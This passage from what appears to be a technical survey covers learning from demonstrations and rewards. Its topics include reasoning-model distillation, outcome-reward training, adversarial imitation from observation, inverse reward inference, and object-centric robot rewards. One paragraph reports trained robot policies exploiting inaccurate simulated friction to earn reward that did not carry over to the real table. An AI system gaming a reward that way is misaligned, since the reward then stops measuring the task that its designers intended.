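|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 14.8 | 19.5 | 16.9 | 20.4 |
| 1.5 | 27.0 | 34.2 | 32.2 | 33.0 |
| 3 | 40.3 | 43.4 | 39.7 | 39.4 |
| 7 | 48.9 | 47.2 | 48.9 | 42.3 |
| 32 | 73.0 | 59.3 | 59.5 | 53.0 |

Student models with up to 3 billion parameters did better with short reasoning, and those with 7 billion or more did better with long reasoning. Four Llama students showed the same pattern. The evidence on teacher size is weaker because only the three smallest of the ten students did better with the small teacher, one of them by less than a point.

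The tokens whose ranking changed most in training were stylistic, such as "wait" and "But". This fits, but doesn't prove, the idea that a small student learns to sound like someone checking their work without gaining the ability to check it. Training on one long solution for every four short ones worked better than training on either kind alone, and raised the 3-billion-parameter student's score to 45.9. A small student can therefore use some harder material if most of the examples are easy enough for it to learn from.

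### Learners that go beyond their demonstrations

For a learner that may become better than its teachers, copying their solutions sets the wrong target. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model called R1-Zero without any worked solutions. As DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, explains, the team suspected that human ways of reasoning might limit what the model would try. They started from a pre-trained model and gave it problems with checkable answers. The model made 16 attempts at each problem. An attempt earned reward for a correct final answer and for putting the reasoning and the answer in the right format, and nothing in the reward judged the reasoning itself. Training then made each attempt more or less likely according to its *advantage*:

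A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

If one of 16 attempts is correct and all 16 have the right format, the correct attempt gets an advantage of about +3.9 and each of the others gets about −0.26.

R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American competition for strong school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, well above the average for human competitors. Its answers grew longer, and it began to check its work and try alternatives. Its answers also mixed English and Chinese and were hard to read. DeepSeek therefore started the next model, R1, on a few thousand demonstrations of readable reasoning. It also added a reward for keeping to one language, though this reward slightly reduced performance. R1-Zero went without worked solutions only during reinforcement learning, since pre-training had already taught it to imitate a great deal of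 human text.

School competitions no longer measure the limit of what AI systems can do. By the autumn of 2026, these systems had solved open problems in mathematics. No teacher could have demonstrated the solutions, because nobody knew them. The solutions don't show how much of the ability came from outcome reward and how much from pre-training.

*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, using the same starting model and equal amounts of computation. In one task, the model had to use arithmetic to make 24 from the values of four playing cards. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In the other task, the model followed directions through city streets. The directions used compass points in training, then "left" and "right" in the test.

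| Test under the changed rule | Starting model | After fine-tuning on demonstrations | After outcome reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, problems solved | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Navigation, correct steps | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |

These results are for the versions with text input, and the versions with pictures gave the same ranking. The fall to 1.3% is what we would expect if the model kept using compass directions after the rule changed. The gain on cards is modest, and part of it came from letting the model revise its answer during reinforcement learning after a checking program responded. With ten rounds of checking, accuracy under the changed rule rose by about 6 points, but with one round it rose by only half a point. The paper's title also overstates the contrast, because good demonstrations can do better than these did. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) tries to close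 the gap by filtering the fine-tuning data, and notes that distillation can beat reinforcement learning at reasoning for fairly small models.

### Does outcome reward add abilities?

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argued that outcome training mostly makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce. It measured *pass@k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Trained models scored higher than the models they had started from when k was 1, but the starting models caught up and overtook them when k reached the tens or hundreds. On one mathematics test, a 32-billion-parameter model given 128 attempts per problem solved about 9% more problems before reinforcement learning than after it.

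A made-up example shows how both results can be true. Suppose a model solves problem A in 30% of attempts and problem B in 1%. Training raises A to 90% and lowers B to zero. The average success rate per attempt rises from 15.5% to 45%. But with 256 attempts, the original model almost certainly solves A and has a 92% chance of solving B, while the trained model can solve only A.

Yue and colleagues read the original model's reasoning on very hard problems it had sometimes got right, because lucky guesses could have inflated its score. On 24 of the 25 problems in one set, it had reached the answer by valid reasoning at least once. The researchers also found that distillation, unlike reinforcement learning, added new patterns of reasoning, because the model trains on a stronger teacher's solutions rather than its own.

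Later work has mostly found that outcome reward both makes models more reliable on problems they could already solve and lets them solve new ones, in unequal amounts. In *Flat-RLVR* (2026), a model trained with a standard method gained the ability to solve 5.4% of problems and lost the ability to solve 6.3%. Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, compared 20 trained models with the reasoning models they started from. When the original often ran out of tokens, most of the change came from whether the model finished within its limit. When the original had enough tokens, training mainly made it more reliable. Problems that the original had failed in all eight attempts added at most 2.1 percentage points, after subtracting the reverse cases. Yang also checked 144 physics problems that only the trained model had solved, and just 3.5% held up on resampling or reading. Eight failures don't show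 that a model can't solve a problem, so the eight-attempt test tends to overstate new abilities. Its small result is therefore fairly strong evidence against large gains in these models, which had at most 32 billion parameters.

Other researchers report that training does expand what a model can do. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that training on small tasks the model can already solve lets it build chains of reasoning that were absent before. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined pairs of problems so that the second needed the answer to the first, and tested the models on chains of three. A 4-billion-parameter model reached 69% accuracy, compared with 40% after ordinary outcome training, and a 30-billion-parameter model reached 78%, compared with 58%. The gains carried over to longer problems than those in training, but average accuracy can't show that the original model would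 have failed in a thousand attempts. In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained a trillion-parameter model. The range of problems it could solve grew at first, and then a long period of training made it more reliable within that range, though they describe the early growth as unlocking dormant pathways.

*On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) offers an explanation for the conflicting results. Models rely heavily on features they already have, so they improve most on easy problems. Training on hard problems can teach them to solve new ones, but they forget how to solve some easy ones. Whether the measured number of solved problems grows depends on how much of this forgetting the test detects.

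Part of the dispute is about what counts as an "ability". Suppose a model finds a proof once in a thousand attempts. A user with a program that checks proofs can already get the proof by sampling enough attempts. But if nobody can tell which attempt is correct, the user gains a great deal when training raises the success rate to 80%, whether or not the ability is new.

### When the learner never succeeds

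A learner must succeed at least once before outcome reward can teach it to succeed more often. If all 16 attempts at a problem fail in the same format, they earn the same reward, so every advantage is zero and the model doesn't change. If a model succeeds once in a thousand attempts on average, only 1.6% of groups of 16 will contain a success. In a small experiment, Yang also found that reward raised the success rate on a problem only after the model had solved it once. Supplying the physical set-up of hard problems changed what the model did during training, but didn't clearly improve its performance on new problems compared with plain outcome training.

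For this reason, training usually starts with demonstrations, which need only raise the success rate above zero before training can switch to reward. DeepSeek could skip the demonstrations because its model already solved 15.6% of the AIME problems. When Chu and colleagues skipped fine-tuning, every run failed because their model rambled so much that the checking program could find no answer to reward. Another option is to start with easier problems, as *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) proposes.

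Starting from demonstrations can also do harm. Chu and colleagues found that reinforcement learning could not fix a model that had trained too long on demonstrations of one rule. In Poisoned Doors, copying first is strictly worse than not copying, because the learner has to unlearn the habit of picking a random door before it can find the code. A learner that has cloned the safe's owner will hardly ever open the notebook, so reward can rarely reinforce opening it. Demonstrations in which the teacher reads the notebook would be a better starting point.

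*On-policy distillation* combines elements of copying and outcome reward. The learner writes its own attempt, as in reinforcement learning. A teacher model then computes its own probabilities for each next token in that attempt, and training moves the learner's probabilities towards them. The learner gets detailed feedback even when an attempt fails, including in situations that its own mistakes lead to, which ordinary demonstrations seldom contain. (Feedback on whether each reasoning step is correct is a different method, covered in a later section.) *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that on-policy distillation is optimal when the expert's feedback is noisy.

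It is also close to the remedy that Ortega and colleagues proposed for self-delusion, which helps only partly in the safe example. If the learner may try again after a wrong code, the teacher's feedback can teach it to stop trusting its guess and try one of the remaining codes. It would then open the safe after 5.5 tries on average. But the teacher still knows the code, so it never recommends checking the notebook.

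Theorists have also asked whether a learner needs to match its teacher's choices when many answers are acceptable. A theorem may have several valid proofs, for example, and a student needs only one. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (2025) assumes that the rule for which answers are correct belongs to a limited set of candidate rules, and assumes nothing about how the demonstrator picks among correct answers. Behaviour cloning, which maximises the probability of the demonstrated answers, can fail in this setting. The paper gives another method, related to Syed and Schapire's, that does nearly as well as the demonstrator. The number of examples it needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidate rules, so going from a thousand candidates to a million doubles it. Getting within ε of a demonstrator who is always right takes a number of examples proportional to 1/ε,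 compared with 1/ε² for Syed and Schapire's method.

The method still needs demonstrations of correct answers, and it is guaranteed only to come close to the demonstrator's performance. To do better than its teacher, a learner needs another way to find out which of its own answers are right.

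## How an observed effect becomes a reward

For a mathematics problem, a short program can compare the learner's final answer with the correct one. Writing a program that recognizes a tidy room or a well-hung sheet is much harder. Designers who have only recordings of a teacher must use them to build a function that gives a numerical score to whatever the learner does.

Suppose recordings show a person carrying parcels from the hall of a building to an office upstairs, always by the stairs. The robot that has to take over the job is on wheels and can't climb stairs, but a longer ramp leads to the same office. A useful reward would lead the robot to take the ramp, even though no recording shows anyone using it.

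### Matching the teacher's transitions

A *transition* is a state together with the state that follows it, such as a parcel on the third stair and then on the fourth. Torabi, Warnell and Stone (2018), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation*, reward a learner for producing transitions like the teacher's. Their method, GAIfO, needs only a record of states, which can be a video. It works as a contest like the one between learner and evaluator in Christiano's game, except that the demonstrations stay fixed:

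1. The learner attempts the task, and the system stores its transitions.
2. A second network, the *discriminator*, looks at transitions from both sources. It trains to output a number D close to 1 for the learner's transitions and close to 0 for the teacher's.
3. The learner trains on the reward −ln D, and the contest starts again.

A transition with D = 0.9 earns 0.1, and one with D = 0.1 earns 2.3. If training succeeds completely, the discriminator can do no better than output 0.5 for every transition, so they all earn 0.69. The finished discriminator is therefore useless as a reward for training another robot. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017) makes this point about GAIL, the earlier method that GAIfO adapts. GAIL's discriminator compares state-action pairs.

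In simulated tasks such as hopping and balancing a pendulum, GAIfO did about as well as GAIL, although only GAIL had the teacher's actions. When it learned from video, GAIfO did worse than the teacher. But it matched a learner that was given similar images and trained on the true reward, so the gap was probably due to the images.

The teacher and learner had the same body in all of these tests, but the wheeled robot can't move a parcel from the third stair to the fourth. It can move one along the ramp, but the recordings contain no such transition, so the discriminator easily classifies the transition as the learner's and the robot gets almost no reward for it. *A Survey of Imitation Learning* (2023) notes that matching is harder when the expert's transitions may be impossible for the learner, and *Learning from Observation* (2025) lists the assumption that the learner can make all of them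 as a main limitation of earlier methods.

One remedy is to give less weight to demonstrations the learner can't follow. Cao and Sadigh, in *Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations from Agents with Varying Dynamics*, let the learner move at random and train a network to predict which action leads from one state to another. The learner uses these predictions to try to follow each demonstration. A demonstration gets a feasibility score of 1 if the learner stays close to it, 0 if the learner strays beyond a set distance, and a value in between otherwise. A second score measures how good the demonstration is, and training favours demonstrations that score highly on both. *Experience-Based Feasibility-Aware Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation under Embodiment Mismatch* (2026) applies a similar idea to GAIfO, weighting individual transitions by whether the robot's own experience suggests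 it can make them.

Filtering helps when some demonstrations suit the learner's body. But every parcel demonstration uses the stairs, so filtering would leave the robot little to learn except how to cross the hall.

### The cost of ignoring actions

Ignoring the teacher's actions loses information even when teacher and learner have identical bodies, and a short derivation shows how much. It uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the block-stacking example, with each KL comparing how often things happen for the learner and for the teacher. By the chain rule, the divergence over two things together is the divergence over one of them, plus the average divergence over the other given the first. A step of behaviour consists of a state s, an action a and a next state s′, and we can split it in two ways:

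KL(s, a, s′) = KL(s, a) + KL(s′ | s, a)

KL(s, a, s′) = KL(s, s′) + KL(a | s, s′)

The left-hand sides are the same, so

KL(s, a) + KL(s′ | s, a) = KL(s, s′) + KL(a | s, s′)

The term KL(s′ | s, a) measures how differently the world responds when the learner and the teacher take the same action. If they have the same body and surroundings, this term is zero. That leaves the identity which Yang, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *Imitation Learning from Observations by Minimizing Inverse Dynamics Disagreement*, proved:

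KL(s, a) = KL(s, s′) + KL(a | s, s′)

GAIL tries to reduce the left-hand side. GAIfO tries to reduce only KL(s, s′), and so ignores any disagreement about which action caused each transition. (Both methods actually use a related measure, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, and Yang and colleagues extend their derivation to it.)

Suppose a teacher opens a door with the right hand nine times in ten, while a learner uses each hand half the time. The door opens either way, so KL(s, s′) is zero. The disagreement about actions is 0.5 ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51 nats, so KL(s, a) is also about 0.51. This disagreement doesn't matter to someone who just wants the door open, but it might if one of the actions takes more effort.

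If only one action can cause each transition, the disagreement is zero and the two objectives are the same. Yang and colleagues tested this in a simple grid world, where a learner might reach the next square by walking or jumping. GAIL and GAIfO did equally well when there was one way to make each move, and GAIfO fell further behind as the number of ways grew. The team then also rewarded the learner for varied behaviour, which limits how large the disagreement can be. On a simulated four-legged robot, this raised the score from −1,415 to 2,800, compared with 5,509 for GAIL, which had the teacher's actions. On a simulated hopping robot, it closed the gap with GAIL.

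When the two bodies obey different dynamics, the extra term stays:

KL(s, s′) = KL(s, a) + KL(s′ | s, a) − KL(a | s, s′)

Suppose that a teacher and a weaker robot both push a heavy door once. The teacher's push opens it 95% of the time and the robot's 70%. The robot has copied the teacher's action perfectly, so KL(s, a) and KL(a | s, s′) are both zero. But the results still differ by

KL(s, s′) = 0.7 ln(0.7/0.95) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.05) ≈ 0.32

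To match the teacher's results, the robot has to do something the teacher didn't do, such as leaning on the door.

We can't calculate the action terms for the wheeled robot. KL(s, a) depends on the ratio between the learner's and the teacher's probabilities of taking the same action, but a robot that sets wheel speeds and a person who bends their knees have no actions in common. If we put both sets of actions in one list, the ratio divides by zero, and the divergence is infinite whatever the robot does. If we keep separate lists, there is no ratio to calculate. KL(s, s′) still works if the state describes only things that both bodies can affect, such as the parcel's position. It also fails if the state includes the person's joint angles.

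### Learning from examples of success

A designer can show what the finished job looks like rather than how to do it, for instance with a few hundred photographs of parcels in the office, however the parcels got there.

The obvious method is to train a classifier to tell successes from other states and use its output as the reward. But the classifier may mistake states unlike its training data for successes, and a learner that searches for high reward may find them. *Variational Inverse Control with Events* (Fu, Singh and colleagues, 2018) proposes a method called VICE, which keeps retraining the classifier with the learner's latest states as counterexamples. If the learner finds a state that the classifier mistakes for a success, the next round of training lowers that state's score.

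They compared VICE with a fixed classifier and with a true signal that gave 1 in the goal region and 0 elsewhere. These are the average final distances from the goal, so lower is better.

| Simulated task | Fixed classifier | VICE | True success signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point moves through a maze | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Four-legged robot crawls to a spot 3 m away | 2.71 | 0.64 | 1.61 |
| Robot arm pushes an object | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.17 |

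VICE beat the true signal in the two harder tasks, probably because its classifier gave partial credit for getting closer. The original version needed an action with every success example, which is awkward for a user to provide. *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* (2019) removed this requirement.

The designer must also decide whether success means reaching the goal once or staying there continuously. In another test, a simulated arm threw a block at a target. The block's closest approach to the target averaged 0.25 when the aim was to be on target at some moment, and 0.36 when the aim was to be on target at every moment.

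Eysenbach, Levine and Salakhutdinov (2021), in *Replacing Rewards with Examples*, skip the separate reward and train a network to predict the chance of future success directly. If q(s, a) is that chance after taking action a in state s, with nearer successes counting for more, then

q(s, a) = (1 − γ) × P(success | s) + γ × (average q at the next step)

Training raises the prediction for the success examples and passes some of that value back to the steps that lead to them. With 200 success examples per task, this method learned to hammer a nail and pick an object from a bin in simulation, while the rival methods made no progress on either task. Both this method and its rivals struggled with harder tasks that used camera images.

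Success examples have a weakness when user and learner differ in ability. By Bayes' rule,

P(success | s) = (share of success examples in state s) / (share of the user's time in state s) × (user's overall success rate)

Designers seldom know how the user spends their time, so most methods use the learner's records, which assumes that the two have the same abilities. Eysenbach and colleagues describe a person who usually puts things away on a shelf at eye level, and a robot that mostly deals with shelves near the floor. Suppose 80% of the success examples show the high shelf and 20% the low one, while the robot's records show the reverse. Dividing each shelf's share of the examples by its share of the records gives 0.8/0.2 = 4 for the high shelf and 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 for the low one. The high shelf looks 16 times better, although both are equally tidy and the high one is harder for the robot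 to reach.

To fix this, they derive a cautious version that assumes the worst about how the user spent their time. It is equivalent to maximising the overlap

Σ √(p × q)

where p is the learner's share of time in each state and q is now that state's share of the success examples. The best policy uses the high shelf 80% of the time, so this brings back the aim of matching the teacher's results. But it is more forgiving than the divergence in the block-stacking example. A robot that can reach only the low shelf scores √0.2, or about 0.45, and a robot that puts nothing away scores zero.

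### Measuring progress across different bodies

A photograph of the finished job doesn't show whether a half-finished attempt is going well. *XIRL* (Zakka, Zeng and colleagues, 2021) learns a measure of progress from videos of several different bodies doing the same task. The videos need no labels or record of actions.

A network φ turns each video frame into a list of numbers. The system takes a frame from one video, finds the frame with the most similar numbers in another video, and then finds the frame in the first video that best matches that one. Training adjusts the network until this round trip ends at the frame where it began. Frames from the same stage of the task then tend to get similar numbers, whichever body appears in them. The reward is

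r(s) = −‖φ(s) − g‖² / κ

where g is the average of φ over the final frames of all the videos and κ is a scaling constant. The reward rises towards zero as the scene comes to look like a finished task.

Zakka and colleagues tested this on a simulated sweeping task with four bodies: three sticks of different lengths and a gripper. The longest stick could sweep up everything at once and took 48 steps on average, while the gripper took 111. They learned a reward from three bodies and used it to train the fourth. The fourth body did better with this reward than with the other learned rewards they tried. A reward learned from videos of people also taught a simulated robot arm to push an object, but the team did not test the method on a physical robot.

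Videos of people on the stairs would teach the network little about how much progress a parcel on the ramp represents. Adding videos of couriers pushing trolleys up the ramp would help.

XIRL also assumes that every video ends in success. Mattson, Aribandi and Brown (2024), in *Representation Alignment from Human Feedback for Cross-Embodiment Reward Learning from Mixed-Quality Demonstrations*, trained it on good and bad attempts at the same sweeping task. The resulting learner couldn't get a single block near the goal, even though the researchers had supplied correct examples of the goal. The reward rose at the end of a failed attempt, probably because training had matched the last frames of failures with those of successes.

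This fault was hard to see from the reward's accuracy, because a reward can rank finished attempts quite well and still give bad guidance at a few critical moments. The faulty reward correctly identified the better of two attempts by the fourth body 75% of the time. Another reward, from a variant of XIRL that Mattson and colleagues had designed for such data, did so only 71% of the time but trained a far better learner.

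### When an inferred reward suits another body

Inverse reinforcement learning is a way to infer the reward that would explain the teacher's choices. Mattson and colleagues quote Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, who wrote in 2000 that reinforcement learning rests on the idea that the reward is "the most succinct, robust, transferable definition of a task". If the robot could infer that the person wants parcels in the office, it could work out for itself that it should take the ramp.

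But as with the person hanging up a cloth, many rewards fit the same behaviour, and some of them fail when the body changes. For instance, we can take any reward r and add a bonus for entering each state and a charge for leaving it:

r̂ = r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Φ can assign any number to each state. Over a whole attempt, the bonuses and penalties cancel except for −Φ at the starting state, so the best policy stays the same. As Fu, Luo and Levine explain, an observer who sees only the teacher's best behaviour can't tell r from r̂.

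To see how this misleads a learner, suppose the discount factor γ is 0.9 and the true reward is 1 when the parcel reaches the office, where the attempt ends. The stairs route takes two steps, from the hall to the stairs and then to the office. The ramp route takes three, from the hall to the bottom of the ramp, then to the top, then to the office. Let Φ be the highest total discounted reward the person can still expect from each place. Φ is 0.9 in the hall, 1 on the stairs, 0.9 at the bottom of the ramp and 1 at the top.

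Suppose the observer records r̂ as a reward for each command in each place, taking s′ from the person's movements. In the hall, the reward for "go to the stairs" is 0.9 × 1 − 0.9 = 0, and the reward for "go to the ramp" is 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.9 = −0.09. The reward for every later step on either route is 0. These rewards fully explain the person's behaviour, since the stairs have the higher total.

The robot accepts the same commands, but when it tries the stairs, it bumps into the first step and stays in the hall. It earns 0 each time, while it would lose 0.09 by taking the ramp.

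| What the robot does | True reward | Inferred reward, based on commands | Inferred reward, based on the robot's own movements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drives at the stairs forever | 0 | 0 | −0.9 |
| Takes the ramp | 0.81 | −0.09 | −0.09 |

A robot that maximises the reward based on commands will drive at the stairs forever. The last column uses the same Φ, but s′ is the state the robot actually reaches. Staying in the hall then gives a penalty of 0.09 at every step, so the robot earns more reward by taking the ramp.

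Fu, Luo and Levine call their method AIRL. They show that, without restrictions, it learns a reward of the command-based kind, which scores each action by how it compares with the teacher's best. They therefore restrict the reward to depend on the current state alone, and let a separate part of the network absorb Φ. They prove that the resulting reward equals the true one up to a constant, and so suits any body, under three conditions:

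- The true reward depends only on the state. A person who takes the stairs to save effort breaks this condition, since effort depends on the action.
- The inferred reward explains how strongly the teacher favours each action over the others, in every state. A person who always takes the stairs doesn't reveal how much worse the ramp is.
- The states are linked. Two states are linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step, or if a chain of such links joins them.

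A chessboard shows why the links matter. A teacher that moves one square up, down or sideways always lands on the other colour. If γ = 0.9, we could add 1 to the reward for each black square and subtract 0.9 for each white one, and the total for every route from a given square would change by the same amount. The teacher's behaviour therefore can't reveal these changes. But a learner that can move diagonally could stay on black squares and collect the extra 1 at every step.

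Fu, Luo and Levine also state the converse, that a reward must depend only on the state to work under all dynamics, and *f-IRL* (2020) repeats both results for another method. The converse is slightly too strong. The reward in the table's last column also depends on the next state, but it ranks policies correctly for any body because its extra terms always cancel.

In one experiment, researchers inferred a reward from a simulated four-legged robot, then shrank and disabled two of its legs. The reward depended only on the robot's state, not its actions. Trained on this state-only reward, the damaged robot learned to turn around and crawl on its two good legs, and scored 130, compared with 316 when trained on the true reward. A policy copied from the undamaged robot scored −59 and did not move forward. But on a simulated running robot whose body stayed the same, training with the state-only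 reward gave a score of 892, compared with 1,840 when the reward could also depend on actions.

More varied demonstrations can also reduce the ambiguity. Suppose the observer watches the person on a day when the stairs are closed. If the command-based reward were right, the person would keep walking into the barrier. Instead, the person takes the ramp, which rules out that reward, although other wrong ones may remain.

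### What a perfect teacher never shows

Inferred rewards also have the problem that a teacher who always succeeds never shows which imperfections matter most. Christiano gives the example of a learner that can build a tall block tower or a stable one, but not one that is both.

Suppose the teacher's reward is

R = w₁ × height + w₂ × stability

with both qualities measured from 0 to 1. The teacher always scores 1 on both, which is the best possible result for any positive weights. The robot can build either a tall, shaky tower (height 1, stability 0.4) or a short, solid one (height 0.5, stability 1). The tall one is better if w₁ is more than 1.2 times w₂, and otherwise the short one is at least as good. A thousand more perfect towers would not help the robot decide. A clumsier teacher, or one who had run out of blocks, would have had to choose, and might have been more informative.

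One option is to ask the teacher questions. In *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering*, the robot asks the user whether some of the states it has reached count as success. The robot can learn from a yes or no whether a shaky tower is acceptable, but not how much height is worth giving up for stability. Christiano adds that the learner needs a model of how people's answers relate to what they want, and no one can observe that relation directly.

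Another reply is to ask for comparisons. In a standard model, which Mattson and colleagues use, the chance that a person prefers attempt A to attempt B is

P(A preferred to B) = e^R(A) / (e^R(A) + e^R(B))

If people prefer the short, solid tower three times out of four, its reward is ln 3, or about 1.1, higher than the other tower's. That gives one equation for the two weights, and comparing other pairs of towers can give more. People can also compare attempts by agents with different bodies.

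When Mattson and colleagues trained a reward on 5,000 comparisons, it worked much better on mixed-quality videos than XIRL had, though not as well as XIRL with only good videos. A program made the comparisons from the true scores, so people's answers would probably be noisier. The reward also gave little credit for further progress once two of the three blocks were in, so the learner tried to push in as many blocks as it could at once and neglected the rest.

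*Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning* treats the task as a game in which the person and the robot share a reward, but only the person knows what it is. This gives the person a reason to teach as well as perform. For instance, they might build a short, solid tower to show that stability matters more than height. This works only if the person knows what the robot is uncertain about and the robot interprets the demonstration as teaching. Otherwise, the robot might infer that the person likes short towers.

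Imperfect teachers reveal more about trade-offs, but the learner then has to separate their choices from their mistakes. In Arbital's *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, Christiano imagines having a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, and unlimited computing power to analyse it. He argues that we still wouldn't know how to work out what the person wants. To do better than the person, the learner needs to know which actions are mistakes, and it doesn't learn that by predicting the person more accurately.

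Existing methods mostly assume that people choose the best action with some random error. Christiano accepts that this can work for a narrow task such as driving from one place to another, but doubts that it can work for designing a city or running a company.

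## Robots rewarded for what happens to the object

A robot can learn a narrow task like putting a plate in a dish rack without anyone working out what the person wants. The designer records how the plate moves in a demonstration and rewards the robot according to how closely it reproduces that motion. This is called an *object-centric reward*, and it ignores how the person's hand moved.

*Crossing the Human-Robot Embodiment Gap with Sim-to-Real RL using One Human Demonstration* (Lum, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes Human2Sim2Robot, a system of this kind that needs one video per task. The robot is an arm with a four-fingered hand much larger than a person's.

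### From one video to a trained robot

1. Someone scans the table and the object with a scanning app, and the team builds a copy of both in a simulator.
2. A person does the task once in front of a camera that records colour and depth.
3. Tracking software finds the object's position and orientation in each frame. This sequence is the path that the robot has to reproduce.
4. Other software estimates the pose of the person's hand shortly before the object starts to move. A program then looks for the robot pose that best lines up the knuckle and fingertips with the person's. Converting a demonstrator's movements into the nearest ones the learner's body allows is called *retargeting*.
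5. A simulated robot starts each attempt close to that pose and practises by reinforcement learning. Training takes 5 to 24 hours and covers roughly a year of simulated practice.
6. The finished policy runs on the real robot without further training.

The hand pose is only a hint about where to start. The reward at each moment depends on the object alone:

r = exp(−α × d)

To calculate d, the system uses three anchor points fixed to the object, each 20 cm from its centre along one of its axes. It measures the distance from each point to that point's target position at that moment in the demonstration, then adds the three distances. The constant α is 10 when distances are in metres.

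If the object is 1 cm out of place but turned the right way, each point is off by 1 cm, so d is 0.03 and the reward is 0.74. At 5 cm the reward falls to 0.22. Turning the object about one of its axes moves only the two points that are not on that axis, and a turn of about 22° lowers the reward as much as a 5 cm shift. Placing the anchor points further out would make orientation affect the reward more. If the object looks the same however far it turns about its own axis, the designer can remove the points that lie off that axis. The choice of points therefore determines which results count as the same, much as the choice of metric did for the block pushed along a table.

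The team also varied the simulated masses, sizes and friction by up to 30% and pushed the object at random during practice, so the robot wouldn't depend on one exact set of physical conditions.

### Seven tasks on the real robot

The robot had to push a snack box, and then a plate, against a fixed box. It also had to tip the snack box onto its side, hold a pitcher over a saucepan, and lift a leaning plate into a dish rack. Two longer tasks combined several such steps. Each method was tested ten times on each task, with partial credit on tasks with several steps.

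| Rival method | How it uses the video | Average lead of Human2Sim2Robot |
|---|---|---|
| Replay | Repeats the person's retargeted hand movements | 67 points |
| Object-aware replay | Repeats them, shifted to where the object now lies | 55 points |
| Behaviour cloning | Trains on 30 object-aware replays made from the video | 68 points |

These leads are large, but the comparison puts copying at a disadvantage. All three competing methods depend on estimates of the hand's pose in every frame, and those estimates go wrong when an object hides the fingers. The cloned policy learned from 30 variations on one flawed conversion, and it would have been stronger if it had learned from hundreds of demonstrations by someone steering the robot itself. Object-aware replay still did well at tipping the snack box, which doesn't need much precision.

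Some of the system's failures occurred because the simulated friction of the table and the fixed objects was slightly wrong, and some policies learned movements that exploited the error. Those movements earned reward in training but were unreliable on the real table, even though the team had varied the friction during training. Other failures happened when the tracker lost sight of the object. (A later section covers reward hacking more generally.)

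### How much of the effect to specify

An object-centric reward can depend on the object's whole path or only on its final position. Lum and colleagues compared four versions in simulation on their hardest task, with three training runs for each. In that task, a plate lies flat on the table beside a fixed box and is too large for the robot to grasp directly. The person in the video tips the plate up against the side of the box, then lifts it and puts it in a rack.

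| What the reward asks of the plate | What happened in training |
|---|---|
| Be in its final position | The robot tried to move the plate straight there, couldn't pick it up, and got stuck |
| Follow a direct path from start to finish | The same |
| Follow the demonstrated path as a series of separate waypoints | The robot learned the task, but slowly and with jerky movements |
| Follow the full demonstrated path | The robot learned fastest and earned the most reward |

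A made-up example shows how the robot gets stuck. Suppose an attempt lasts 100 steps and the reward at each step depends only on how close the plate is to its final position. Nudging the plate as near to the rack as possible earns 0.1 per step, or 10 in total. Tipping the plate up, gripping it and racking it earns 0.02 per step for 40 steps and nearly 1 for the other 60, or about 61. But a robot that has learned to tip the plate and can't yet lift it earns only 0.02 per step, or 2 in total. Nudging earns more, so the robot gives up tipping before it learns that tipping lets it grip and rack the plate. When the reward is based on the plate's full path, tipping earns reward straight away.

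The plate's path therefore includes part of the person's method. Rewarding a robot for matching the full path helps if the robot needs the same method, but could hinder it otherwise. For example, a robot with a suction cup could lift the plate straight off the table, but the reward would penalise it for not tipping the plate.

The path also includes the person's timing, because the target position moves at the speed of the video. Training ends an attempt when d passes 25 cm, which happens once the object is a little over 8 cm behind. If the person slid the plate at 20 cm per second and a robot could manage only 10, every attempt would end within a second. Like the slow block-stacker, that robot would need a target that doesn't move ahead until the robot catches up.

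The team also tested how much of the person's hand movement to use. Starting the robot in its rest position, with its hand open above the plate, or in the right pose but 20 cm further away all gave much worse results than starting from the person's pose. That one frame of hand data was therefore valuable, but the remaining frames added little. With an extra reward for keeping its fingertips where the person's had been, the robot learned more slowly because it first worked on matching the hand. After full training, it was not substantially better than the robot without this reward. A version that replayed the whole hand movement and learned only corrections to it did much worse.

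The trained robot grasped the plate differently from the person. The person raised it with the ring and little fingers before taking hold of it, while the robot tipped it with its ring finger and then gripped it between its index and middle fingers.

All of this comes from one task, and the comparison uses reward during training and the robot's behavior, not counts of successful real attempts. The result for the final position probably depends on the detour. For the one-armed robot with the cloth, the final arrangement was a sufficient target, but its designers used a search procedure to find the intermediate steps.

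### A gripper that learns from a hand

Dan, Kedia and colleagues (2025), in *X-Sim*, used an arm with a simple gripper, which has less in common with a human hand, and took nothing from the person's hand at all. Their reward picks out a number of waypoints along the object's path. Apart from a term for bringing the gripper close to the object and some smaller bonuses, it is

r = (1 − tanh(a × distance)) + (1 − tanh(b × angle)) + 2i

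The distance and angle measure how far the object is from waypoint i, and a and b are scaling constants. The function tanh rises from 0 towards 1 as its input grows, so each bracket is at most 1.

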